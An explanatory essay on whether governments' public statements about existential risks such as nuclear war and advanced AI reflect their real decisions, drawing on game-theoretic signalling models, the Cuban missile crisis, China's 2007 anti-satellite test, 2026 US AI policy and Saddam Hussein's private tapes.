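# Whether governments' public statements on existential risk reflect their actual decisions

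## What the question means and how a statement can count as evidence

Governments make public statements about dangers that could kill much or all of humanity, including nuclear war, engineered disease, extreme climate change and, more recently, advanced artificial intelligence. In treaties, summit declarations, speeches and social media posts, they say how grave a danger is and whether they would join others in limiting it. Rival governments, companies and voters have to act on these statements because they can't see most of the deliberation behind them. Scholars of international relations have long studied how far outsiders can rely on such statements, using evidence from game theory, archives, experiments and the record of kept and broken promises.

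Two statements that US President Donald Trump made twenty days apart show why it can be hard for an outsider to predict American policy from public statements. On 14 September 2026, he posted that the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX" and that the only guardrail the technology needed was a strong and smart president (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). On 4 October, he announced a federal AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal...*, 2026).

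The post suggested that the government would leave AI alone, while the announcement suggested that it was preparing to control AI, although Trump gave the task force the aim of keeping America in the lead. Neither fits very well with what followed. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, by the journalist Stan (2026), describes the task force's first official meeting in mid-October. At the meeting, the task force adopted its charter, started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, and commissioned a report on the risks. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notice of incidents. According to a White House account, nobody at the meeting discussed new laws or rules.

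An executive order that Trump had signed three months earlier, in June, was a better guide than either statement. It required federal agencies to expand their oversight of advanced AI systems. In it, Trump asked developers for a month's access to new models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) recounts that the earlier draft had fallen through two weeks before the signing, after complaints from industry. Someone who knew only this would have predicted some oversight on terms the companies could accept, and would have come closer to October's events than a reader of the September post. One case picked with hindsight proves little, but it does show a difference between two things that commentary on governments tends to confuse.

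### Definitions

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as an unrecoverable collapse. Governments seldom refer to risks this severe in official texts. They usually write "catastrophic", which also covers much smaller events, so a government that warns of a catastrophic cyberattack on the power grid has taken no position on extinction. The risk report that Trump's task force commissioned covers cybersecurity and critical infrastructure in one part, biosecurity and dual-use applications in another, and "model control and accountability" in a third. Only the third part is close to the fear that Trump had called a hoax.

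A stated position is what a government says in public that it believes, wants or will do. That position can be hard to establish. Politicians often say that their country must win the AI race. They may only mean a race to better chatbots, according to *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a page from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns of extinction from AI. But a listener who worries about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) hears a plan to build it. The page also cites an adviser, consulted in June 2025, who thought that Congress, with some important exceptions, did not believe AI companies that said they were working on superintelligence.

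Conduct is what a government does, in public or in secret, through its orders, budgets, laws, deployments, programmes and votes. Some acts are both statements and conduct. Trump's October post, for example, made a statement about a task force and also appointed one.

The question could be about sincerity or follow-through. A statement is sincere if it matches what the speaker believes or intends at the time. It is followed through if later conduct matches it, whatever the speaker intended. A leader can sincerely promise a treaty and never get it ratified, or promise one only to win approval and find that the civil service carries it out. An outsider who wants to know what a government will do cares about follow-through, and about sincerity only so far as it helps predict follow-through.

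An official can say something false without lying. On 14 October 1962 McGeorge Bundy, an assistant to President John F. Kennedy, said on television that there was no present evidence of a major Soviet offensive capability in Cuba. An American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missiles there that day. Bundy had not seen the pictures, so he may have believed what he said. But his denial also served a White House campaign against Republican critics before the November elections, which makes it harder to tell how far he was stating his belief and how far he was serving that campaign.

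### Four ways words and conduct come apart

The simplest case is a lie. In May 1960, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 over Soviet territory, and American officials said, knowing it was false, that a weather research aircraft had gone astray. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then revealed that the pilot was alive and in custody. Had the pilot died and the wreck burned, the lie might never have been exposed. Lists of proven government lies therefore call for care, because they include only the ones that somebody exposed.

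A speaker can also be sincere but lack the power to deliver. Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and the Senate voted it down three years later. That obstacle was visible from outside, but the political scientist Graham Allison (1968) described a less visible one in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*. He re-examined the naval blockade that Kennedy imposed on Cuba after the missiles were discovered. The British ambassador had suggested stopping Soviet ships closer to the island, to give Khrushchev more time to back down. Kennedy agreed and, according to published accounts, overruled an angry Navy. Allison checked this story against the position of the first ship the Navy boarded, 180 miles northeast of Nassau, and how long the Navy had trailed it. He concluded that the destroyers were still on their original arc, 500 miles from Cuba's eastern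 tip, though he admitted that his reconstruction was partly speculative. If it is right, the Navy did not carry out the president's clear order to move its ships, even during a nuclear crisis.

A government's position can also change without anyone having been deceptive. Trump began his second term by revoking Joe Biden's executive order on AI oversight, and more than 16 months passed before he issued a fuller order of his own, as ABC News noted. That reversal doesn't imply that Biden deceived anyone. A position that depends on one leader's signature may end with that leader's term, or sooner if the leader has a change of mind.

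Finally, the ministry that makes a statement may not be the one that makes the decision, and this is the hardest mismatch to see from abroad. Allison's paper is the classic source for this point. He thought foreign policy was made by a "conglomerate of large organizations and political actors", although most people explain it as though a nation were a single rational person who picks the best means to a goal. In his account of bureaucratic politics, officials bargain from the positions they hold, and those positions shape what they see and want, which he summed up with the aphorism "Where you stand depends on where you sit". In an American dispute over the B-36 bomber, an admiral called the aircraft a bad gamble with national security, while the secretary of the Air Force said that it could destroy targets that might take armies years to reach. Both could be sincere. Such bargaining often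 produces something that none of the participants intended.

Public statements come out of the same process. Departments clear a president's major speeches before delivery. Allison pointed out that a leader who needs a coalition behind a decision often has to keep both the choice and the reasons for it vague, so that different people can agree to slightly different things. Vague wording in a declaration on catastrophic risk may therefore reflect the need for agreement at home, with no intent to mislead anyone abroad.

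Conduct can mislead for the same reason. In the 1960s the Soviet Union was building missile defences while it seemed to be seeking better relations with the United States, and the American president called this a paradox. Allison answered that the defences seemed to come from one Soviet organisation, the PVO, which was following its own priorities and budget. An outsider who took them as proof that Soviet leaders were insincere about détente would have treated one organisation's routine as the leadership's choice.

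China's anti-satellite weapon test in January 2007 shows both the appeal and the weakness of this reading. On 11 January a Chinese missile destroyed an old Chinese weather satellite. Eight days later, when the American government was already discussing the test publicly, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that he really did not know about it and restated China's opposition to weapons in space. The ministry took 12 days to confirm the test publicly. An analysis for the Carnegie Endowment (2007), a Washington think tank, took this as a strong sign that nobody had told the ministry. Gregory Kulacki and Jeffrey Lewis, who spoke at the Carnegie Endowment that November, warned more generally against treating China as a unified, rational decision maker.

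In *Rogue Warriors?*, Mulvenon set out three possibilities for how much China's leaders knew. President Hu Jintao may have known nothing, he may have known of the programme but not the date, or the leaders may have known everything and misjudged the foreign reaction. Mulvenon found the second possibility the most plausible and added that outsiders might never know. SpaceNews carried an argument against the idea of a rogue army. China's defence white paper of December 2006 had dropped the passage on space arms control that several earlier editions contained. The Foreign Ministry and other civilian bodies help to write the white paper, so somebody outside the army had probably agreed to the change.

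Allison conceded that reliable information about bargaining inside a government is rare, so his account is easy to apply after the event but hard to test. It is also convenient for a government caught making a false statement, because ignorance within a ministry is a more charitable explanation than lying.

### Why existential risks are a hard case

Researchers can compare a central bank's statements about interest rates with hundreds of its past decisions. They have no such record for human extinction or a large nuclear war, so they have to rely on related cases such as arms treaties, weapons programmes and smaller disasters. How well evidence from those cases applies to existential risk is a matter of judgement.

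Governments also keep much of the relevant conduct secret, and sometimes a rival government helps keep the secret. American agencies had watched earlier Chinese anti-satellite tests and said nothing about them; Mulvenon mentions reports of three failures. A member of the public comparing China's statements with its actions in 2006 would have missed tests that both governments knew about.

A government can promise never to use a certain weapon, or to stop an AI project if it becomes too dangerous, and then go decades without facing a situation that tests the promise. By then, the people who made it will probably have left office. If the promise is still unbroken, it may have restrained someone, or no one may ever have been tempted to break it.

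A single statement usually has several audiences. In his September posts, Trump was responding to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, who had called for more government oversight. He posted on a morning when share prices were slipping at the prospect of a slower AI build-out, and in the run-up to midterm elections. He also called China the only party happy with the campaign against AI. A statement that suits so many purposes is weak evidence of any one belief, unless it is what CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls a costly signal, one whose sender would lose something by backing down.

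### How much a statement should move an outsider

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes "weak evidence" exact. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of willing governments that would make the statement, divided by the share of unwilling governments that would make it. "Willing" here means ready to limit the danger if others do the same.

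Suppose, using invented figures, that an outsider starts with a 30% chance that a government is willing to cooperate, and the government then declares that it supports international limits. Suppose 90% of willing governments would say this, and 60% of unwilling ones would too, because it sounds good and requires nothing of them. The odds before the statement are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 60, or 1.5. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 0.64, or a probability of 39%.

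Counting governments gives the same answer. Of 100 such governments, 30 are willing to cooperate, and 27 of those make the declaration. Of the 70 unwilling, 42 make it. So 69 governments make the declaration, and 27 of them, or 39%, are willing. Although nearly all willing governments make the declaration, an outsider who hears it should still expect the government not to cooperate.

The table keeps the starting chance at 30% and changes only how often each kind of government makes the statement.

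| Willing governments that say it | Unwilling governments that say it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of willingness after hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 39% |
| 100% | 60% | 1.7 | 42% |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 79% |
| 30% | 3% | 10 | 81% |

Getting every willing government to make the statement adds about three percentage points, while cutting the share of unwilling governments that make it from 60% to 10% adds forty. The statement in the bottom row is the most informative of the four, even though most willing governments never make it. The top of the ratio, the share of willing governments that make the statement, cannot exceed 100%, so if 60% of unwilling governments would make it too, the ratio cannot exceed 1.7. A statement's reliability therefore depends mainly on how rarely unwilling governments make it.

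Unfortunately, outsiders know least about the share of unwilling speakers. Estimating it requires finding governments whose unwillingness later came to light and checking what they had said in public beforehand.

The same rule applies to silence. In the example, 3 of the 30 willing governments say nothing, and so do 28 of the 70 unwilling ones. An outsider who expected the declaration and did not hear it should lower their estimate that the government is willing from 30% to about 10%, a much bigger change than the declaration would have justified. This is why the missing passage in China's 2006 white paper deserved attention. Opposing space weapons on paper was easy, and the spokesman kept doing so after the test. A government that still held that position had little reason to leave it out.

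## What game theory says about when words reveal intentions

How many governments would copy a sincere statement without being willing to act on it depends on what they would gain. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to work this out. In its models of communication, a speaker knows something that a listener doesn't, and the listener considers which kinds of speaker would benefit from each message.

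Most official statements about catastrophic risk are close to cheap talk, meaning statements that a government can make or go back on without penalty. In game theory models, cheap talk can inform a listener, but only to the extent that the speaker's interests allow. The models don't support a common, stronger view, summarised by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, that observers should ignore such statements because governments with bad plans could make them just as easily as governments with good ones.

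### Free talk about how serious a danger is

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much cheap talk can convey when the speaker and the listener want somewhat different things. In its best-known example, the speaker privately knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Here, the speaker is a government and the number represents how dangerous a technology is. A rival government hears the speaker's statement and chooses a level of precaution, also between 0 and 1. The rival wants precaution to match the danger, while the speaker wants it to exceed the danger by a fixed amount b, the speaker's bias, which both sides know. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the precaution taken and the level it wanted.

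Suppose that b is 0.1 and that the rival takes statements at face value. A government that knows the danger is 0.5 will announce 0.6 to get the precaution it wants. The rival can foresee this and subtract 0.1, so the government announces 0.7 instead, and so on. The rival therefore can't rely on exact figures, but it can rely on vague statements, because a government that can only choose between "minor" and "serious" has no way to exaggerate slightly.

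Where the line between the two words falls follows from the speaker's incentives. Call it x. On hearing "minor", the rival knows that the danger lies between 0 and x and chooses the middle, x/2. On hearing "serious", it chooses the middle of the upper range, (1 + x)/2. A government exactly on the line must have no preference between the two words, so the precaution it wants, x + b, has to lie halfway between the two responses:

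x + b = x/2 + 1/4, which gives x = 1/2 − 2b

With the bias b at 0.1, a government says "minor" when the danger is below a cutoff of 0.3 and "serious" when it is above. The rival responds to "minor" with precaution of 0.15 and to "serious" with 0.65. A government that knows the danger is 0.25 wants precaution of 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it honestly says "minor". At a danger of 0.35 it wants 0.45, so it says "serious". A third word would be possible only with a bias below 1/12, or about 0.08. Once the bias reaches 1/4, the cutoff falls to zero and every government says "serious", so the word conveys no information about the danger.

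When a government gains from sounding more worried than it is, its warning is therefore true but imprecise. At a bias of 0.1, "serious" covers the top 70% of the range. Every government that puts the danger above 0.5 says it, and so do 40% of those that put it lower, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.5. "Minor" is more precise because it covers only the bottom 30%. If a government instead gains from sounding calm, perhaps because it is building the technology and wants no foreign interference, the cutoff moves to 0.7 and a warning becomes the more precise message. An outsider therefore needs to know whether a government wants to sound more worried or calmer than it is before deciding how seriously to take its warning. That can be hard to determine, since a government may want its rivals to slow down and its own companies to carry on.

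Even a two-word vocabulary cuts the rival's average squared error by 63% at a bias of 0.1 and by 27% at 0.2. But such talk is only one possible equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour in which neither side can do better by changing only its own part. In another, the listener ignores everything and the speaker, who knows this, says whatever comes to mind. Shared interests therefore make informative talk possible but don't guarantee it. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects incorrect statements in the original proof and leaves the theorem intact. A bigger difficulty in applying the theorem to governments is that it assumes the listener knows the speaker's bias, b.

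### Promises to cooperate

Much of what governments say about catastrophic risk is a promise to hold back if others do. The economist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that such a promise can be worthless even when both sides would like to keep it. His example is a version of the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together. The table gives the payoff to one player.

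| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| I cooperate | 9 | 0 |
| I defect | 8 | 7 |

Both players do best if both cooperate. A player who promises to cooperate and expects the other to believe it does better by keeping the promise, getting 9 instead of 8. But cooperating is the better choice only for a player who thinks the other is at least seven-eighths likely to cooperate, and a cautious player may decide to defect. Aumann pointed out that this player would still promise to cooperate, because a defector gets 8 if the other cooperates and 7 if not. Players therefore make the same promise whether they plan to cooperate or defect, so the likelihood ratio is 1. In Aumann's words, an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do".

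The argument depends on the lone defector's payoff of 8. If it were 7, a player who meant to defect would gain nothing by lying, and if it were 6, that player would lose by lying. So the value of a promise of restraint as evidence depends on whether a government that plans to go ahead would benefit from its rival holding back, as it usually would in an arms competition.

Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, tested the argument on students in Barcelona, who played for small sums. In each round, students were paired randomly and anonymously. One student in each pair ticked a box to tell the other which move he or she intended to make, and then both chose. Each earned 90 pesetas if both cooperated and 70 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the defector earned 80 and the cooperator between 0 and 50, depending on the version of the game. Without messages, students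 cooperated 35% of the time. When messages were allowed, senders promised to cooperate in 315 of 330 rounds and kept the promise in 296 of those, and receivers of that promise cooperated just as often. Lowering the payoff for a lone cooperator from 50 to 0 made almost no difference.

Aumann's logic was sound, but the students did not follow it, and Charness offers a clue to why. In another set of sessions, senders had to choose their move before writing the message, and everyone knew this. The payoffs were the same, but a promise to cooperate now led to mutual cooperation only 46% of the time, and Charness could not statistically distinguish the results from those without messages. Of six groups, two cooperated almost throughout, two soon stopped, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. Senders who have not yet chosen may talk themselves into cooperating, but a promise from someone who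 has already chosen to defect can only be a cover-up. By analogy, a pledge that a government makes while its policy is still open deserves more weight than one it makes after funding the programme in question.

These findings have limits. Charness also had students play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Senders still promised to cooperate 79% of the time, but only about a tenth of all moves were cooperative. In an earlier experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton, which used a game like Aumann's but had both players send messages at once, communication raised cooperation only from 19% to 42%. The students also risked only the price of a coffee, far less than what is at stake when a cabinet decides whether to give up a weapon. The results do show that free promises can change behaviour when keeping them is in the speaker's interest, but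 an outsider often can't tell whether keeping a promise is in a government's interest.

### Paying to be believed

A government can also do something that an insincere government would find too expensive. Suppose that a rival's trust is worth 10 to any government, and that a government can earn it by opening its laboratories to foreign inspectors. One with nothing to hide loses some commercial secrets, which costs it 4. One with a hidden weapons programme would lose the programme, at a cost of 15. The honest government comes out 6 ahead by opening up and the dishonest one would end up 5 behind, so only the honest one does it. Game theorists call this outcome separation, and the condition for it is:

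cost to a sincere government < value of being trusted < cost to an insincere government

If inspectors are easy to fool and the dishonest government would lose only 8, both kinds of government accept inspections and the rival learns nothing. If inspections expose so many secrets that the honest government loses 12, neither accepts them. Even a large sacrifice therefore proves sincerity only if a lying government would lose more by making it than it would gain. A liar may well gain more from being trusted than an honest government would, because it can exploit the rival's trust. If trust were worth 20 to the dishonest government, losing 15 would no longer deter it.

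Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, divided costly signals into two types. A leader who sinks costs incurs them immediately, whatever happens later, for example by mobilising troops. A leader who ties hands creates a cost that they will incur only if they break the commitment. Tying hands appeals to sincere leaders because they expect never to incur that cost. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either type of signal and do better on average by tying their hands. However, the absence of bluffing depends on treating the two types separately. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilisation does both, because it costs money immediately and also improves a country's chances in a war. When he included both effects in one model, bluffing became possible.

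Audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers for backing down from a public commitment, are the standard example of tied hands. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis in which two leaders choose at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate, and audience costs rise as the confrontation goes on. Suppose, with invented figures, that a leader would lose 5 by fighting and nothing by backing down quietly, and so would back down. If the leader first vows on television to stand firm, and voters would punish a retreat with a loss of 8, fighting becomes the better choice. The vow has changed what the leader will do, so the rival has to take it seriously. Fearon inferred that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states, because their leaders have more to fear from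 domestic audiences. Archival research and experiments are needed to test whether real publics punish leaders in this way.

Fearon's example is a threat, but the statements that matter for limiting a shared danger are mostly promises of restraint. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) argues that audience costs work less well for such promises. Voters who care about national strength will punish a leader who abandons a threat, but they have little reason to punish one who abandons a concession to a rival. A leader could publicly adopt a peaceful ideology to make any aggression embarrassing, but that would also constrain the country against other enemies. Allies might punish a broken promise, but only if they disapprove of the breach, matter to the country that committed it, and could plausibly leave the alliance. If Yoder is right, a pledge to limit a dangerous weapon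 gains less credibility from being public than a threat to use one does.

Private statements can also be informative. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* discusses a case in which Germany privately told Russia its position in noncommittal language. German leaders staked no reputation at home and made no explicit sacrifice, yet the message conveyed information. One way this can happen is that a state that expects opposition may arm or look for new allies, so a government has reason not to signal opposition unless it means it. A friendly message carries no such risk, so reassurance is again harder to make credible.

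### Kydd's model of reassurance

Even when reassuring a rival is hard, it may be possible in steps. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) addresses the security dilemma, in which states that want only safety arm against one another because none can be sure that the others are harmless. Its central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

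*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes a game in which each of two states is either benign or hostile and knows only its own type. A benign state gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it defects while the other cooperates. A hostile state's payoffs for these two outcomes are reversed, so it prefers to exploit a cooperator. Either type gets 0 if both defect and −1 if it cooperates while the other defects. The states play twice, and the first round can have smaller or larger stakes than the second. A state's trust is the probability it assigns to the other being benign.

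Suppose trust is one in three, the stakes are equal in both rounds, and benign states open by cooperating while hostile ones open by defecting. If two states both cooperate in the first round, each then knows the other is benign, and they cooperate again. A benign state that cooperates at the start has a one-in-three chance of gaining 2 in each round and a two-in-three chance of losing 1, for an average of 0.67. Defecting at the start would bring it only 0.33. A hostile state could pretend to be benign, gain 1 in the first round and exploit its victim for 2 in the second. But it might also meet another hostile state, so pretending is worth 0.33 on average, while defecting at once is worth 0.67, and hostile states, like benign ones, do best by revealing their type.

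If the first-round stakes are only a fifth of the second-round stakes, the hostile state gives up very little by behaving well at first, so it pretends, and early cooperation no longer proves that a state is benign. If they are three times the second-round stakes, cooperating becomes too risky for the benign state. By the same calculation, for any level of trust t below one half, the benign state can show its intentions by cooperating early when the first-round stakes are between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t) times the second-round stakes.

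| Trust | Smallest workable first step | Largest workable first step |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The range never closes entirely, so Kydd could later write that benign states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". But the table also shows that this may help little in practice. At 5% trust, the first step has to be worth between 10% and 11% of what comes after, and two governments that don't know each other's payoffs are unlikely to choose a step within a range that narrow. When Yoder and Haynes had students play the game, the pattern matched Kydd's expectations, but cooperation was much rarer. Mikhail Gorbachev's cuts to Soviet forces, which scholars often cite as a successful case, were large.

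The model also holds fixed several things that change in reality, including power. Yoder points out that a rising state with hostile aims has good reason to behave well while it is weak, since opposition now would keep it from gaining the strength it expects to have later. American observers faced this problem in the early 2000s, when China cooperated with American-led institutions as either a friendly state or a patient hostile one would have. Cooperation can also leave a benign state vulnerable to third parties. A country that gives up missiles to reassure one neighbour has fewer to use against all the others, so even sincere governments may not send the signal. Not sending it is then weaker evidence about a government's intentions, but the signals that remain are mostly weak ones that a hostile government can copy.

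Observers may also not know the motive behind an act. Yoder lists four possible motives for China's push for control of the South China Sea: natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping, and national identity. Only some of these threaten interests that the United States considers vital, and a government with hostile aims would naturally claim a motive that does not. Nazi Germany, for example, presented its expansion as the reunification of ethnic Germans.

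Negotiators who openly disagree have less of this problem. Yoder draws on another of Trager's models, in which two states bargain over two issues. A state that admits it cares less about one issue gives up its chance of winning on that issue, which makes its claim to care about the other believable, even though the claim is only talk. In the 1960s the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more credible. By the same logic, a government reveals more by listing which limits it would accept and which it would refuse than by welcoming limits in general.

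### Signals, indices and evidence that others can check

Before economists formalised any of this, the political scientist Robert Jervis drew a related distinction between signals and indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Signals are statements or acts, such as a diplomatic note or a formal warning, whose meaning rests on a shared understanding between sender and receiver. A dishonest government can send them as easily as an honest one. Indices are statements or acts that observers believe are tied to a government's real capabilities or intentions, and so can't be produced at will. A leader's public speech is a signal, while the same leader's words on an intercepted telephone call are an index, as long as the leader doesn't know that anyone is listening.

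An index is defined by what observers believe, so it can mislead them. A government that learns what its rivals treat as an index can fake it. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used dummy equipment and false radio traffic to simulate an army that did not exist, because they knew what German intelligence officers looked for. Observers can also be wrong about what an index shows, as Washington was if Allison was right about the Soviet missile defences.

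Jervis's indices and the economists' costly signals overlap, but an observer trusts an index because faking it seems impossible, and a costly signal because faking it seems unprofitable. Inspection makes a claim more like an index. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces one class of models to 1981 work by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. In these models a speaker can withhold evidence but can't falsify it, so silence becomes revealing. If five governments have hidden zero, one, two, three and four banned weapons, and each can admit inspectors or refuse, the government with none admits them. Observers then know that the other four have hidden at least one each, and assume an average of 2.5. The government with one weapon would rather have people know that than assume 2.5, so it admits inspectors too. This raises the average for the rest, and the process continues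 until only the government with four weapons refuses.

This unravelling can stop early if observers don't know the evidence exists or if showing it is difficult or risky. A government with legitimate military secrets, for example, may refuse inspection to protect them even if it has no banned weapons.

### Whether anyone can know a great power's intentions

Some scholars think none of these devices is good enough. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014), the political scientist Sebastian Rosato argued that neither what a state is like at home nor what it does abroad is a reliable basis for judging its intentions, meaning its plans to use or threaten force. He explained the argument more fully the following year in an International Security policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*.

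Rosato begins with the point that only a handful of people know a state's plans for using force against a major rival, even in a democracy. Those people want to keep the plans secret and can lie if pressed. Outsiders therefore have to infer the plans from other evidence, and Rosato goes through the kinds they could use.

The first of these is a state's domestic character. Historians with full archives still argue about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or domination, so contemporaries could hardly have known. Even a correct answer would reveal little about what a state will do, because one that wants only security may try to get it by destroying a rival. Rosato rejects shared ideology as a guide to intentions because Germany fought four other liberal great powers in the First World War, though many of Germany's enemies would have disputed that it was liberal. He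 also argues that democratic institutions do little to restrain leaders, because leaders control the information voters would need.

In his view, behaviour reveals intentions no better than words do. Great powers rarely make deep cuts to their arsenals because such cuts are dangerous. They can't prove themselves peaceful by buying only defensive weapons, because nobody can reliably tell these from offensive ones, as delegates discovered at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932. The major security institutions have allowed no penalties for breaking their rules, so a state risks little by joining one. Past conduct is a guide to intentions only while the leader, the leader's goals and the circumstances stay the same.

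States also have reasons to mislead. An aggressor tries to look peaceful, and a peaceful state may try to look fierce to deter attack. Finally, even perfect knowledge of a state's present intentions would not reveal its future ones, because leaders are replaced or change their minds. Rosato concluded that the United States and China would be unable to persuade each other of their peaceful intentions, and that conflict between great powers in Asia "is destiny".

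Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen responded to Rosato in the same journal, in *Correspondence* (2015). Each had long defended a kind of evidence that Rosato dismisses. Glaser argues that states can show restraint through the size and type of forces they build, and that a gamble on cooperation is sometimes safer than the hostility that arming would provoke. Kydd's model directly counters the claim that behaviour can't separate benign states from hostile ones, because in the model the two behave differently even when trust is low. Haas has argued that leaders judge how threatening another state is largely by how far its ideology is from their own, and Owen that liberal governments trust those they regard as liberal. Haas's and Owen's claims are partly about how leaders form beliefs, and leaders can be confident but wrong.

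Much of the disagreement is about what counts as knowing a government's intentions. Rosato shows that outsiders can seldom be confident of them, but evidence that falls well short of giving confidence can still be useful. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a government is willing to cooperate, then sees a signal that a willing government is three times as likely to send as an unwilling one. The outsider should raise the estimate to 56%. Nobody should stake a country's survival on those odds, but they could justify a small first step that would have been foolish at 30%.

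Rosato's later chapter *Against Optimism* addresses the related argument that many weak clues can together make a strong case. The arithmetic supports his opponents if the clues are independent. Five clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise a 30% probability to about 76%. But five speeches that the same officials drafted to serve the same strategy are close to a single clue, which would raise it only to about 39%. A budget, an intercepted call and an inspection report are harder for one office to coordinate.

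Rosato's point about the future is harder to answer, because no signal from today's government can show what future leaders will want. A government can at most leave its successors with institutions, inspections and penalties that make it awkward to change course, and Rosato doubts that these bind great powers. One way to test that doubt is to count how often great powers have kept earlier commitments.

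Game theory models can't settle whether governments' public statements reflect their decisions, because the results depend on quantities that the models take as given. For example, whether an offer of inspections proves anything depends on whether a cheat would lose 15 or 8. How to read a warning depends on the speaker's bias, and how credible a promise of restraint is depends on what a defector would gain. Yoder says of his own comparison that how often states tie their hands or sink costs is "ultimately an empirical question". How many unwilling governments make cooperative statements anyway is also an empirical question. Governments rarely publish these figures, but historians can sometimes estimate them decades later from papers that officials never expected outsiders to read.

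## Public words compared with private records

Historians can check a leader's public words only if they have a private record, meaning a tape, minute, memo or plan that its makers did not expect outsiders to see. Very few leaders have a private record extensive enough to show how they usually talked. Some researchers have used these records to score thousands of sentences by computer, while others have looked for the decisions behind particular public statements. The two approaches give rather different impressions of how honest leaders are.

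### Saddam Hussein's tapes

When American forces invaded Iraq in 2003, they captured thousands of recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings and telephone calls. Saddam had wanted a record of what his ministers promised him and did not expect it to become public. Woods, Palkki and Stout later published transcripts in *The Saddam Tapes*. The political scientists Stephen Dyson and Alexandra Raleigh (2014) assembled 58,000 words of Saddam's private talk from that book and other tapes, and compared them with 330,000 words from his public speeches and interviews on international affairs between 1977 and 2000.

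A computer program scored both sets of words on four traits. For two of them, it classifies each verb by who is acting and whether the act is friendly or hostile. Suppose a leader says, "We offered talks and kept our promises. They threatened us, seized our ships and later released the crews." The leader's own side has two friendly verbs and no hostile ones, so it scores +1, the maximum. The other side has one friendly verb and two hostile ones, so it scores (1 − 2)/3, or about −0.33. The program measures the third trait, belief in one's ability to control events, as the share of all verbs that describe the leader's own side, here two out of five. For the fourth, complexity, it compares tentative words such as "possibility" with definite ones such as "absolutely".

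Fuller versions of the method also grade each verb by strength. *The Public and Private Beliefs of Margaret Thatcher* (Kostoulas, 2019), a Leiden University thesis, gives the scale, from −3 for punishing, through −2 for threatening and −1 for opposing, up to +3 for rewarding. The method doesn't test whether a sentence is true, so the program counts a friendly act even if the leader in the example never offered talks.

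Dyson and Raleigh scored Saddam on each trait across all topics, and then separately on the United States, Iran and Israel, which gave 16 pairs of public and private scores. In 13 of them, both scores fell on the same side of the average for 110 world leaders. Saddam saw the world as hostile both in public and in private, and was confident in both settings that he could shape it. The most consistent difference was in complexity, as he sounded more certain in public than among his advisers. David Palkki, who helped to run the archive that held the tapes, had reached a similar view from them, judging Saddam "generally sincere in his public rhetoric".

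Speaking more simply in public than in private is not necessarily deceptive. *Assessing Integrative Complexity at a Distance*, a chapter on a related measure, treats complexity as varying with a person's circumstances, which differ greatly between a rally and a planning meeting.

However, the count of 13 out of 16 makes the match look closer than it was. Converting the friendliness scores back into the share of verbs that were friendly makes the gaps easier to see. For the average world leader, that share is 77% for the leader's own side and 67% for others.

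| Topic | Own side, in public | Own side, in private | Others, in public | Others, in private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | 68% | 63% | 57% | 56% |
| United States | 69% | 43% | 47% | 60% |
| Iran | 67% | 59% | 54% | 47% |
| Israel | 59% | 61% | 47% | 45% |

The public and private figures are close across all topics, but not on the United States. On that topic, Saddam described Iraq's own behaviour as mostly friendly in public and mostly hostile in private. He also made the Americans sound more hostile in public than he did in private, as one would expect from someone presenting his side as the injured party. The figures for Iraq's behaviour, 69% friendly in public and 43% in private, still count as a match under the same-side test because both are below the average leader's 77%. Dyson and Raleigh called these differences of degree, which is fair if the question is whether Saddam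 was hostile, but the difference would have mattered to an American official who wanted to know what Iraq planned to do. The private figures for the United States rest on only about 7,000 words, so they are less certain than the overall ones.

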